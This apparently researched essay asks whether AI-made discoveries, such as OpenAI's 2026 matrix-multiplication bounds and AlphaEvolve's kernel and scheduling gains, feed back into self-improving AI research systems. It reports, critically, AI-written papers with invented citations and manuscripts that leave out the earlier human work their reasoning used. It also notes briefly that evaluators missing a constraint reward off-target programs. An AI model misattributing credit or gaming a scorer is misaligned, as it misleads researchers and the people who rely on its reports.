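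The papers are uneven in quality. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes submitting three of them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the bar for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below the bar, and none of the three came close to the standard of the main conference. People had helped choose the three by picking the most promising work at each major stage. Common faults include underdeveloped ideas, incorrect code, experimental errors and invented citations.

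The researchers also built an automatic reviewer, which predicted real acceptance decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Its scores for the system's papers rose with better underlying language models and with more computing power for experiments. Vector Institute concludes that the present system is "a floor, not a ceiling". That may well be right, but the improvement came from newer models that companies had built in the usual way, so it isn't evidence that The AI Scientist gets better by reading its own archive.

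### OpenAI's results from May to October 2026

The examples from mathematics are much stronger. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Independent mathematicians checked the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche de zeci de*.

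Other researchers soon built on this AI-made result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. An AI-made result can therefore lead to further discoveries, though in these cases human mathematicians recognized its other uses.

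The ten advances themselves followed in August. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model that OpenAI released a month later as GPT-6 Astra:

- tighter upper limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions;
- tighter upper limits on the size of error-correcting codes;
- a group (an algebraic description of symmetries) that is "non-sofic", meaning that shuffles of finite sets cannot approximate it;
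- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which said that an associated algebra determines certain groups uniquely;
- new lower limits on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant;
- a proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially;
- a proof that the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, is hard even to solve approximately;
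- the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it;
- a much higher lower limit on how many points can be joined in k colours without making a triangle of one colour;
- answers to two Erdős problems about graphs that avoid given patterns.

OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find these solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of failures, which OpenAI didn't give (Willison, 2026, *1st August 2026*). OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

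People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote a Lean version of each argument. The Lean files list twelve main results and give their review status as "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Specialists took the results seriously at once. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on the quantum game problem, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that this batch "hits home" in a way the earlier ones hadn't. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that the lower bound for arithmetic circuits excited him most.

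Lean matters here because OpenAI's judgement of its proofs hasn't always been reliable. In February the company ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rated at least five of the attempts as likely to be correct, and withdrew the company's earlier belief that a sixth was correct after experts reviewed it.

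### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to NDTV, the company calls the collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". Some of the manuscripts are almost 200 pages long.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 families of papers involving famous problems and recorded which ones relied on other OpenAI manuscripts. This survey is the closest thing to a direct count of AI results built on other AI results. Xie marks only two of the main results as relying on other manuscripts, though several smaller papers also rely on the main paper in their own family.

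One of the two dependent results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks for a procedure that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers or fractions. The manuscript argues that no such procedure exists. Its proof uses a second OpenAI manuscript, about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur in number theory. That second manuscript relies on an unrefereed August preprint by the mathematician J. A. Thorne. A serious error in any of the three papers may invalidate the proof. Neither OpenAI manuscript has a Lean version, and neither does the other dependent result, on a formula of Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer.

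The small number may partly reflect timing. Going by OpenAI's file names, most of the main papers in the survey are dated within a few days of each other in late September, which left little time for one to draw on another. The two that do are dated 6 and 7 October, among the latest in the set. Reuse may become more common as results accumulate, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

The survey also includes an example of reuse from outside OpenAI. One manuscript proves a lower bound on the size of three-layer circuits. Xie used Claude to pick out the proof's most useful lemma, and reports that the lemma also gives a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. The proof of this second bound is to appear in a separate paper. One AI system wrote the lemma and another helped find it, but a person decided to look for it and chose where to apply it.

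Xie's survey is limited because AI systems did most of the reading and Xie ran none of the Lean files. Of the 38 families, 19 are labeled as having their main result covered by Lean, but Xie inspected only part of the claim in two of those.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The best-known sequence in OpenAI's mathematics concerns matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices by the school method, a computer calculates n<sup>2</sup> entries with n multiplications each, or n<sup>3</sup> multiplications in total.

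In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works when each entry is a block of numbers, so two 4-by-4 matrices take 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each time the matrix width n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8. The total therefore grows as n<sup>2.807</sup>, because 2<sup>2.807</sup> is about 7.

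The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), describes the slowest possible growth in the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices as n increases. Alman and Vassilevska Williams define it as the smallest number for which n<sup>ω+ε</sup> operations are enough, up to a constant factor, for every ε above zero. It can't be below 2, because just writing down the n<sup>2</sup> entries of the answer takes n<sup>2</sup> operations (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Many researchers hoped it was exactly 2. Decades of work after Strassen had brought the best upper bound down to about 2.371.

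An OpenAI manuscript dated 2 October lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. That is a large step for this problem, since other recent improvements had changed only the third decimal place or later. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) says OpenAI also had a companion bound of 2.258, but Xie lists no other OpenAI manuscript that the proof of 9/4 depends on.

The proof starts from polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each seems to take a<sup>2</sup> multiplications. But the product has only 2a − 1 coefficients, so a computer can evaluate both polynomials at 2a − 1 points, multiply the matching values, and reconstruct the product from those. (Additions and multiplications by fixed numbers don't affect the exponent, so the count leaves them out.) The manuscript shows how to get matrix products out of this saving. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*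 (2026) states the consequence for every whole number a from 2 upwards. In the long run, as the method is applied again and again, multiplying matrices with a<sup>8</sup> rows costs no more than (2a − 1)<sup>18</sup> multiplications. This gives

ω ≤ (18 × log(2a − 1)) / (8 × log a)

As a grows, the two logarithms become nearly equal and the bound slowly approaches 18/8, or 9/4. It is 2.88 for a = 10, 2.48 for a = 1,000 and 2.36 for a = 1,000,000. Only the last beats the old record, and it involves matrices with 10<sup>48</sup> rows, which are too large for any computer.

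The original proof doesn't supply an algorithm. It uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, a collection of measures that each assign a size to every problem of this kind. Strassen proved that an upper limit on all of these measures is also an upper limit on the computation required, even if nobody has written down the method that achieves it. The manuscript's main new step separates several blocks of a calculation that share one of their inputs. Xie explains that this step keeps all the blocks but increases the computation fivefold, whereas earlier methods kept at most one block.

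Other researchers took up the result within weeks. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gives a different, self-contained proof with explicit algorithms. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains the proof and examines the limits of its method, and *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) uses the new exponent to lower the theoretical running time of an optimization method. These papers are better evidence for the bound than a referee's approval, since a second proof by another route would be very unlikely if the bound were false.

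### The matching lower bound

On 24 November OpenAI published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which claims that no method can achieve an exponent (ω) below 9/4. Proving a lower bound like this requires ruling out every possible method, whereas a single method is enough to prove an upper bound. Nobody had previously proved that ω was greater than 2. HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) quotes a post saying that the model had been working on the lower bound since the October release.

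Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the argument, which goes by contradiction:

1. Consider the task of checking whether a list contains any item twice. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours.
2. Suppose that matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4. The manuscript argues that this would provide identities for merging many such networks, each with its own list, into one smaller network.
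3. Repeated merging would bring the number of components and wires below the minimum that the manuscript derives for this kind of checking.
4. That is impossible, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

The manuscript also claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up. For 4-by-4 matrices this gives 12, far below the 48 multiplications used by the best known method for complex numbers, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025. The minimum exceeds the number of entries in the answer only when n is above 16, and it matters only for how fast it grows as n increases.

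The November proof doesn't appear to build on the October one. Neither Kasanmascheff's outline nor the one in iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* uses the October upper bound, and a proof that every method is slow doesn't need a fast one. The October result is needed only for the final statement, that ω is exactly 9/4. It probably still helped the search, because it gave the model a number to aim at and ruled out any higher minimum.

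The lower bound may depend on a different paper. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that the bound's geometric basis comes from work on Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors (the arrays that describe problems like matrix multiplication). Dir.bg doesn't say whether OpenAI's model also wrote that paper. If it did, this would be the most important case so far of one AI-made theorem depending on another. On present evidence, one AI system made two major advances on the same matrix problem, and they are at most loosely connected.

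### Who has checked the matrix results

The evidence for the two bounds differs, and it is weaker still for two other claims in the November manuscript:

| Claim | Lean | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| ω is at most 9/4 | OpenAI supplied a version for complex numbers | Other researchers have proved it again |
| ω is at least 9/4 | Three proof checkers accepted a version without division | No published expert assessment by 26 November |
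| A minimum of n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 for every size | Not covered | None reported |
| Checking a list for repeats needs circuits that grow faster than the list | Not fully covered | One expert is confident, but nobody has formally reviewed it |

Carlos Toledo organized the audit that used the three proof checkers, with AI assistance. Kasanmascheff writes that OpenAI's own Lean files cover methods that use division, while iXBT and Mediafax write that they don't. The disagreement matters less for the exponent than it seems, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help with calculations of this type, at least over infinite number systems such as the real numbers.

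In a September preprint, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that ω is 2. His construction writes the matrix product as a limit of simpler formulas and then recovers the exact product by interpolation, which he claims works over every field. He and OpenAI can't both be right, so if the Lean theorem states OpenAI's claim correctly, Sun's construction must contain a mistake. Lean can't confirm that the claim was stated correctly, as the misread Erdős problems showed, but the definition of ω is short and standard, so a specialist can compare it with the Lean version fairly quickly. On this evidence, OpenAI's claim is much more likely to be correct.

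Kasanmascheff also reports Aaronson's argument that software can verify a proof before mathematicians understand its ideas. Others can use such a theorem, but its methods are hard for them to adapt. A later paper, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026), already uses a numerical result from OpenAI's lower bound. It states that this part assumes the bound, so readers know which part to discard if the bound turns out to be wrong.

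### A circuit result that the model left in passing

Step 3 of the November proof depends on a minimum size for any Boolean circuit that checks a list for repeats. Boolean circuits, which make up computers, are networks of components that each combine a few bits. Outside researchers noticed that this minimum was remarkable in itself, because it grows faster than in proportion to the input. Every minimum that anyone had previously proved for general circuits on problems of this kind grew only in proportion. Infobae, retelling a New Scientist report of 4 December, quotes Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as calling such problems essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

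Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, who also spotted the circuit result, thinks it may be more important than the theorem about matrices. It bears on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zamir suggested that the chance of anyone ever settling that question might have risen from 1% to 5%. He is sure that the circuit result is correct, because it needs little mathematics beyond what Lean has checked, but he found the manuscript confusing, long and badly written. Williams sees a completely new framework in the manuscript but can't yet explain precisely how the method works.

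The circuit bound appeared in the model's abstract only as a step towards the matrix theorem, which was the task. Zamir didn't know whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. This is a weakness in a loop where AI extends AI's work, because a system can't build on a discovery that nobody has recognized as one. It may be fairly easy to fix. Xie's survey used AI readers to search long proofs for reusable parts, and a similar reader might have flagged the circuit bound. But recognizing its importance would have required knowing that circuit theorists had wanted such a result for fifty years, and judging that they would care about it more than about the theorem in the title.

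### Weak research and missing credit

Mathematics gives AI systems precise questions and, with Lean, a dependable way to check answers, but most research has neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

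The result comes from only two cases, both companies have since released stronger models, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, it fits what happened with The AI Scientist. The agents could write code and run experiments, but they were weak at deciding what to test and what the results showed. Work like this would do harm on a server like AgentRxiv, because the next agent would find a complete paper with working code and no sign that an expert had rejected its conclusions.

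OpenAI's mathematics has also been criticized over credit. In October 2025 one of its executives announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions that already existed, and the company faced a backlash. The 2026 results are mostly new theorems, but some use earlier ideas without attribution. For about a quarter of the 38 families, Xie names a close predecessor that the manuscript doesn't cite. One of these is the October matrix paper, whose argument follows a template from Alman and Li's 2026 work on Strassen's theory.

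In some cases the model's reasoning evidently included the earlier work. OpenAI released summaries of that reasoning for a few of the manuscripts. The summary for a paper on the motion of charged particles cites Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper leaves them out. The same happened with two earlier papers on spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. OpenAI has argued that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated would misrepresent how it came about. By the same reasoning, leaving out the people whose ideas the system used also misrepresents how the proof came about.

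Missing citations also make the literature less reliable for later systems. Suppose an AI system reads a human paper from 2025 and an OpenAI manuscript that takes its main idea from that paper. If the manuscript doesn't cite the paper, the system may treat them as independent discoveries and trust the idea more than it should. It would also miss whatever the earlier paper says about where the method fails.

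## From scientific discoveries to better AI systems

For the discovery loop to continue, an AI system's result has to do more than advance mathematics or biology. It also has to make an AI system better at finding the next one. Proponents often assume this link, but most discoveries change nothing that an AI system depends on. How well a system discovers depends on its programs, its training data and the computing power available to it. A discovery can therefore help by four main routes:

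1. a faster algorithm or program for the work that AI systems do;
2. better chips or a cheaper supply of energy;
3. more training data;
4. reasoning skill that a model gains in one field and can use in another.

A better program is the quickest kind of discovery to put to use, because a company can install it on computers it already owns, sometimes within weeks. The evidence for this route is also the strongest, and it includes a measured saving in the training of Google's Gemini models.

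Chips take longer because designing one often takes years (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*), and a factory then has to make it. A new material can take decades because manufacturers have to test it, produce it in quantity and build it into products. The best evidence here is a small change an AI system made to one circuit in a Google chip.

New training data can help as soon as a company trains its next model, usually some months later. AlphaProof and GNoME remain the best evidence that AI-made discoveries can improve AI systems, although the improvement was in AlphaProof's ability to find more proofs and GNoME's ability to find more crystals.

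Reasoning skill would take about as long to carry over, because it also requires training. This kind of transfer matters most for the strongest form of the claim, since a model that got better at physics by working on chemistry would need no new chips or programs. The best evidence is Absolute Zero, in which training on code puzzles also raised a model's mathematics scores. But a computer can generate and check millions of puzzles, while a laboratory may confirm a few dozen discoveries a year. Nobody has shown that so few examples, however important, would teach a model as much.

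### Why a new enzyme or alloy rarely helps

Suppose an AI system discovers an enzyme that breaks down plastic and an alloy that makes aircraft lighter. Both may be worth a lot of money, but data centres use neither. Both discoveries could still be added to the training data, but training a model on the enzyme probably won't make it better at finding other enzymes.

A few enzymes could help AI indirectly by making measurements cheaper or more accurate. Most DNA sequencing machines depend on enzymes, so a more accurate enzyme would give biological models better data. GPT-5's cheaper recipe for making proteins could help in the same way, and so can better software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that improving a program that corrects sequencing mistakes cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In all these cases, someone still has to collect the extra data and train a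 model on it, and that model would mainly be better at biology.

New materials are most likely to help if they carry heat away from chips, waste less electricity on its way to them, or store data using less energy. Their effect depends on how much of the total cost they affect. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of training a model, a discovery that halved the price of electricity would reduce the training cost by 5%. The effect could be much larger for a company that can't get enough power to run all its chips, because a new source of power would let it use the idle ones.

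Some discoveries speed up the search for others. According to Google DeepMind, the chemistry software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. The chip company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Both speedups could eventually lead to better computer hardware, but only after people make and test what they find in simulation.

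### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, is the clearest example of AI-made programs being used to train AI. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, but it has to run. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

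1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually by naming a passage of code and writing its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where it may become a parent in a later round.

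In the version that Novikov and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, produced most of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. A full evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing time, for instance when it involves training a model, so the evaluator can work in stages and reject programs that fail a short test before running a long one.

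AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, because if the system always built on the highest-scoring one, it could soon run out of ways to improve it. The database combines separate populations, called islands, with a method that keeps the best program of each of several types. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of what can define a type. A short program might therefore be kept even if a longer one scores higher, and a later edit might make it the best of all. One of the matrix multiplication programs took 15 successive edits to reach.

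Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which ones matter. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when the system always started from the original program, when the prompts contained no background, and when it used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve therefore benefits from better language models as well as from its accumulated programs. But the language model's weights don't change during a search. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds as a natural next step, but they don't report having done this.

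People still decide what counts as an improvement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, who spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator that lacks a constraint will give high scores to programs that solve a different problem.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving came from assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while half its processors are free, and no new job can then use those processors. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing a machine that makes this less common. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

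−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives. A machine where the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One where it would take 80% of the processing capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, so the rule favours machines that the job would fill evenly.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google then tested it on more recent workloads and installed it throughout its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year. The 0.7% figure is Google's own, but it was measured after installation, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

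The saving in training Gemini came from a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so that is about the most that speeding it up further could have saved.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time, although Google's accounts differ on how much. It cut the work on the kernel from several months to days according to Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks to days according to the company's announcement. Either saving would let Google try more ideas, which could be worth more than the 1%.

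AlphaEvolve made a small contribution to chip design by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Google's engineers checked and accepted the change, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process also found it independently. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also credited the system with finding better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The company's update doesn't give a newer figure for training Gemini.

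These results complete a version of the loop, since Gemini helped write a program that made Gemini cheaper to train. But a 1% saving makes a model better only if the company uses it for more training or research, and even then it adds little. A company whose computing power doubles every year gains 1% in about five days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that it takes months for such an improvement to help the next version of AlphaEvolve.

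### Why a better matrix theorem may not speed up a chip

AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices and a faster matrix multiplication kernel, but the kernel's speedup didn't come from the new method. The kernel does the same arithmetic as before. AlphaEvolve changed its tiling, which is how the program cuts large matrices into blocks that suit the chip's memory. Chips can often multiply numbers faster than they can fetch them, so good tiling saves time without reducing the number of multiplications.

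OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication has an exponent of at most 9/4 is even further from practical use, because an exponent ignores constant factors. Suppose the school method takes n<sup>3</sup> steps and a new one takes C × n<sup>2.25</sup>. The new method is faster only when n is greater than C<sup>4/3</sup>. If C is 1,000, it is faster for matrices with more than 10,000 rows, which might be useful. If C is 1,000,000, the matrices need more than 100 million rows, and storing one would take about 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per entry. The construction behind the 9/4 bound needs matrices far larger than that before it beats the previous record.

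New methods are also at a disadvantage on AI chips, which contain large grids of components that multiply and add in the pattern of the school method. One round of Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight, but in its original form it needs 18 additions or subtractions of whole blocks, and the chip has to move the data for all of them. It can also increase rounding errors, which matters because AI chips save time by using low-precision numbers. The 48-multiplication method has a further disadvantage because it relies on complex numbers, while AI mostly uses real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

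A theorem can still help if it gives engineers an idea that works at practical problem sizes. But turning a proof into a faster chip or program could take weeks or much longer, and it may never happen. Only a test on real hardware can show that a new method saves time.

### AI systems that do AI research

Most discoveries reach AI only indirectly, so several groups have applied AI to AI research itself. Four recent systems give a good idea of how far this has come: the Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced; ASI-Evolve, from Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*; AIDE², from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*; and Organon, from Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*. They differ in what the AI was free to change:

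| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow | The language model, the coding tests and the method of choosing which version to edit |
| ASI-Evolve | The design, training data and training algorithm of other models | The language model proposing the changes, the evaluation and the overall procedure |
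| AIDE² | The code that controls an agent's search, memory and prompts | The language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a change |
| Organon | Its search methods, tools and memory, and its procedures for revising them | The problem, the official evaluator and the number of attempts |

The first three could give the language model doing the research better instructions and tools, but none of them retrained it.

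#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has it edit its own code, usually in response to a recent failure. The edited agent then attempts a set of programming problems and can join the archive.

The system started with an agent that solved 20% of the problems in a selection from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and reached 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the language model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the gain came from the code around it. A run took about two weeks, and the final agent was still weaker than the best commercial ones.

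Editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so *Darwin Godel Machine* assumes that better scores on programming problems reflect a better ability to self-improve. There is some evidence for this, because the full system did better than one in which the original agent made all the edits. But an agent could get much better at fixing faults in other people's software without getting much better at inventing a better agent.

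Later systems have higher reported scores. On the same set of 60 SWE-bench problems, one reached 56.7% and another reached 78.3%, a difference of 13 problems. But the systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of that difference came from better self-improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that researchers have worked mostly on choosing which agent to edit and have neglected the edit itself, which is usually based on one attempt at one task. It reports better results on two sets of programming problems with a system that compares several agents before making a change.

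#### ASI-Evolve

ASI-Evolve worked on the design and training of new models instead of its own code. One part of the system proposes a change, another runs the experiment, and a third writes up the lessons for later rounds. The system also starts with a collection of human knowledge, which for model design contained about 150 entries from 100 papers.

That work aimed to improve attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others. In 1,773 rounds, the system produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, an efficient design by human researchers. Xu and colleagues trained five of them as larger models with about 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% on tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design.

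Most of that gain came on tests that the system had used during its search. The best design beat DeltaNet by about 1.5 points on those tests, but by only 0.25 points on six tests kept out of the search. The designs may also run more slowly than the human ones on real chips, because ASI-Evolve didn't write the specialized low-level code needed to make them fast. Nearly half of the 105 successful designs drew on the human knowledge base, and Xu and colleagues classed only 6.6% as novel.

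The system did better at cleaning training data. It wrote rules for removing duplicates, leftover web code and other noise from a large collection of text. A model with 3 billion weights trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1% across 18 tests, compared with 40.2% for the same model trained on the original text and 42.4% for the best of the other human-made collections. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cleaning the text raised the score from 27.5% to 46.1%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so some of that rise may come from the model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

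ASI-Evolve also devised new reinforcement learning algorithms. The best one raised a model's score on one year's AIME, a mathematics contest, from 20% to about 32%. The contest has only 30 questions, so this is a gain of between three and four correct answers. Some of the gain may be luck, because Xu and colleagues picked the best of many algorithms the system had tried, but improvements on several other mathematics tests make it unlikely that all of it was.

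Xu and colleagues describe these results as a closed loop for AI self-improvement, but they didn't use the new designs, data and algorithms to build a better model for running ASI-Evolve. The experiments show that AI can improve parts of AI development, at least for small models, but not that the improved models would be better at making further improvements. One of the designs also improved predictions of which drugs bind to which proteins, so AI research can produce tools for other sciences.

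#### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², built by Weco AI, comes closest to testing whether an improved system is better at making further improvements. It has two levels. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model or writing a faster algorithm, with a fixed budget for each task. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The outer level keeps a rewrite only if it raises the inner agent's average score on data the inner agent never sees.

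In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent balances five strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it gives the language model short summaries instead of the full history. On some tests, the summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which leaves more of the budget for trying solutions.

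The improvement carried over to new tasks. On four outside tests, the final agent did at least as well as the human-built one. In one test, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, although the run had included no weather or physics tasks. The improved agents found nearly the same changes on every attempt, while the original and human-built agents got comparable results at most once in three attempts. This is some of the best evidence that automated AI research can produce a system that is better at scientific work, although a computer could still score the work.

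However, Weco's human-built agent, not the agents it improved, proposed every rewrite in the main run. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run was recursive in the sense that each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the improved agent from step 47 rewrite a copy of itself and, for comparison, had the human-built agent rewrite another copy of the improved agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 for the improved agent's runs and 0.782 for the human-built agent's. The improved agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. They say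 more runs would be too expensive.

The test shows that an AI-improved agent can take over the job of making improvements without obviously doing worse. That is an achievement, since the agent it replaced took two years of human work. But self-improvement speeds up only if an agent does the job better than its predecessor, and this experiment didn't find one that did.

#### Organon

Organon can change more of its own procedure than AIDE² can. It works on one problem at a time and periodically stops to inspect its progress. If it has spent most of its attempts on variations of one solution, for instance, it can write a tool that measures this and then change how it chooses what to try next. It can also revise the tools and procedures it uses to decide on such changes.

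Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks. On ten optimization problems, its average score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, a system that can revise only certain parts of its search. This suggests that greater freedom to revise the search helps. The comparison doesn't show whether Organon's later revisions were better than its earlier ones because it had already improved itself or because it had learned more about the problem.

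### What the laboratories measure

The leading AI companies can test self-improvement on a scale that outside researchers can't afford, but most of what they publish measures how much work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's codebase in May. This measure doesn't distinguish a routine test from the few lines that make a new training method work, and it doesn't show who had the idea.

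Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is more relevant to the question. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", a level at which people still supervise the work. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

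Even if the 26% is accurate, it isn't enough to work out how much faster research has become. If Claude took over 26% of the working time and finished its part instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend time checking Claude's work. It could be larger if Claude ran many useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

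OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a share. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

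These measures describe how much of the work AI does and how much supervision it needs. They don't measure whether each model is better at improving AI than the one before it. A company could test this with a larger version of the ignition test. An old model and a new one would each run the same research programme with the same computing power, and people would compare the resulting models without knowing which programme produced each.

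## Whether each round of improvement speeds up the next

Self-improvement can slow down even if each AI system is better at research than the last. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each new system faces a harder problem. Suppose a new system does research twice as fast as the one before. If the next improvement of the same size requires 1.5 times as much work as the previous one, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. If it requires three times as much work, it will take 1.5 times as long.

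### A simple model of the loop

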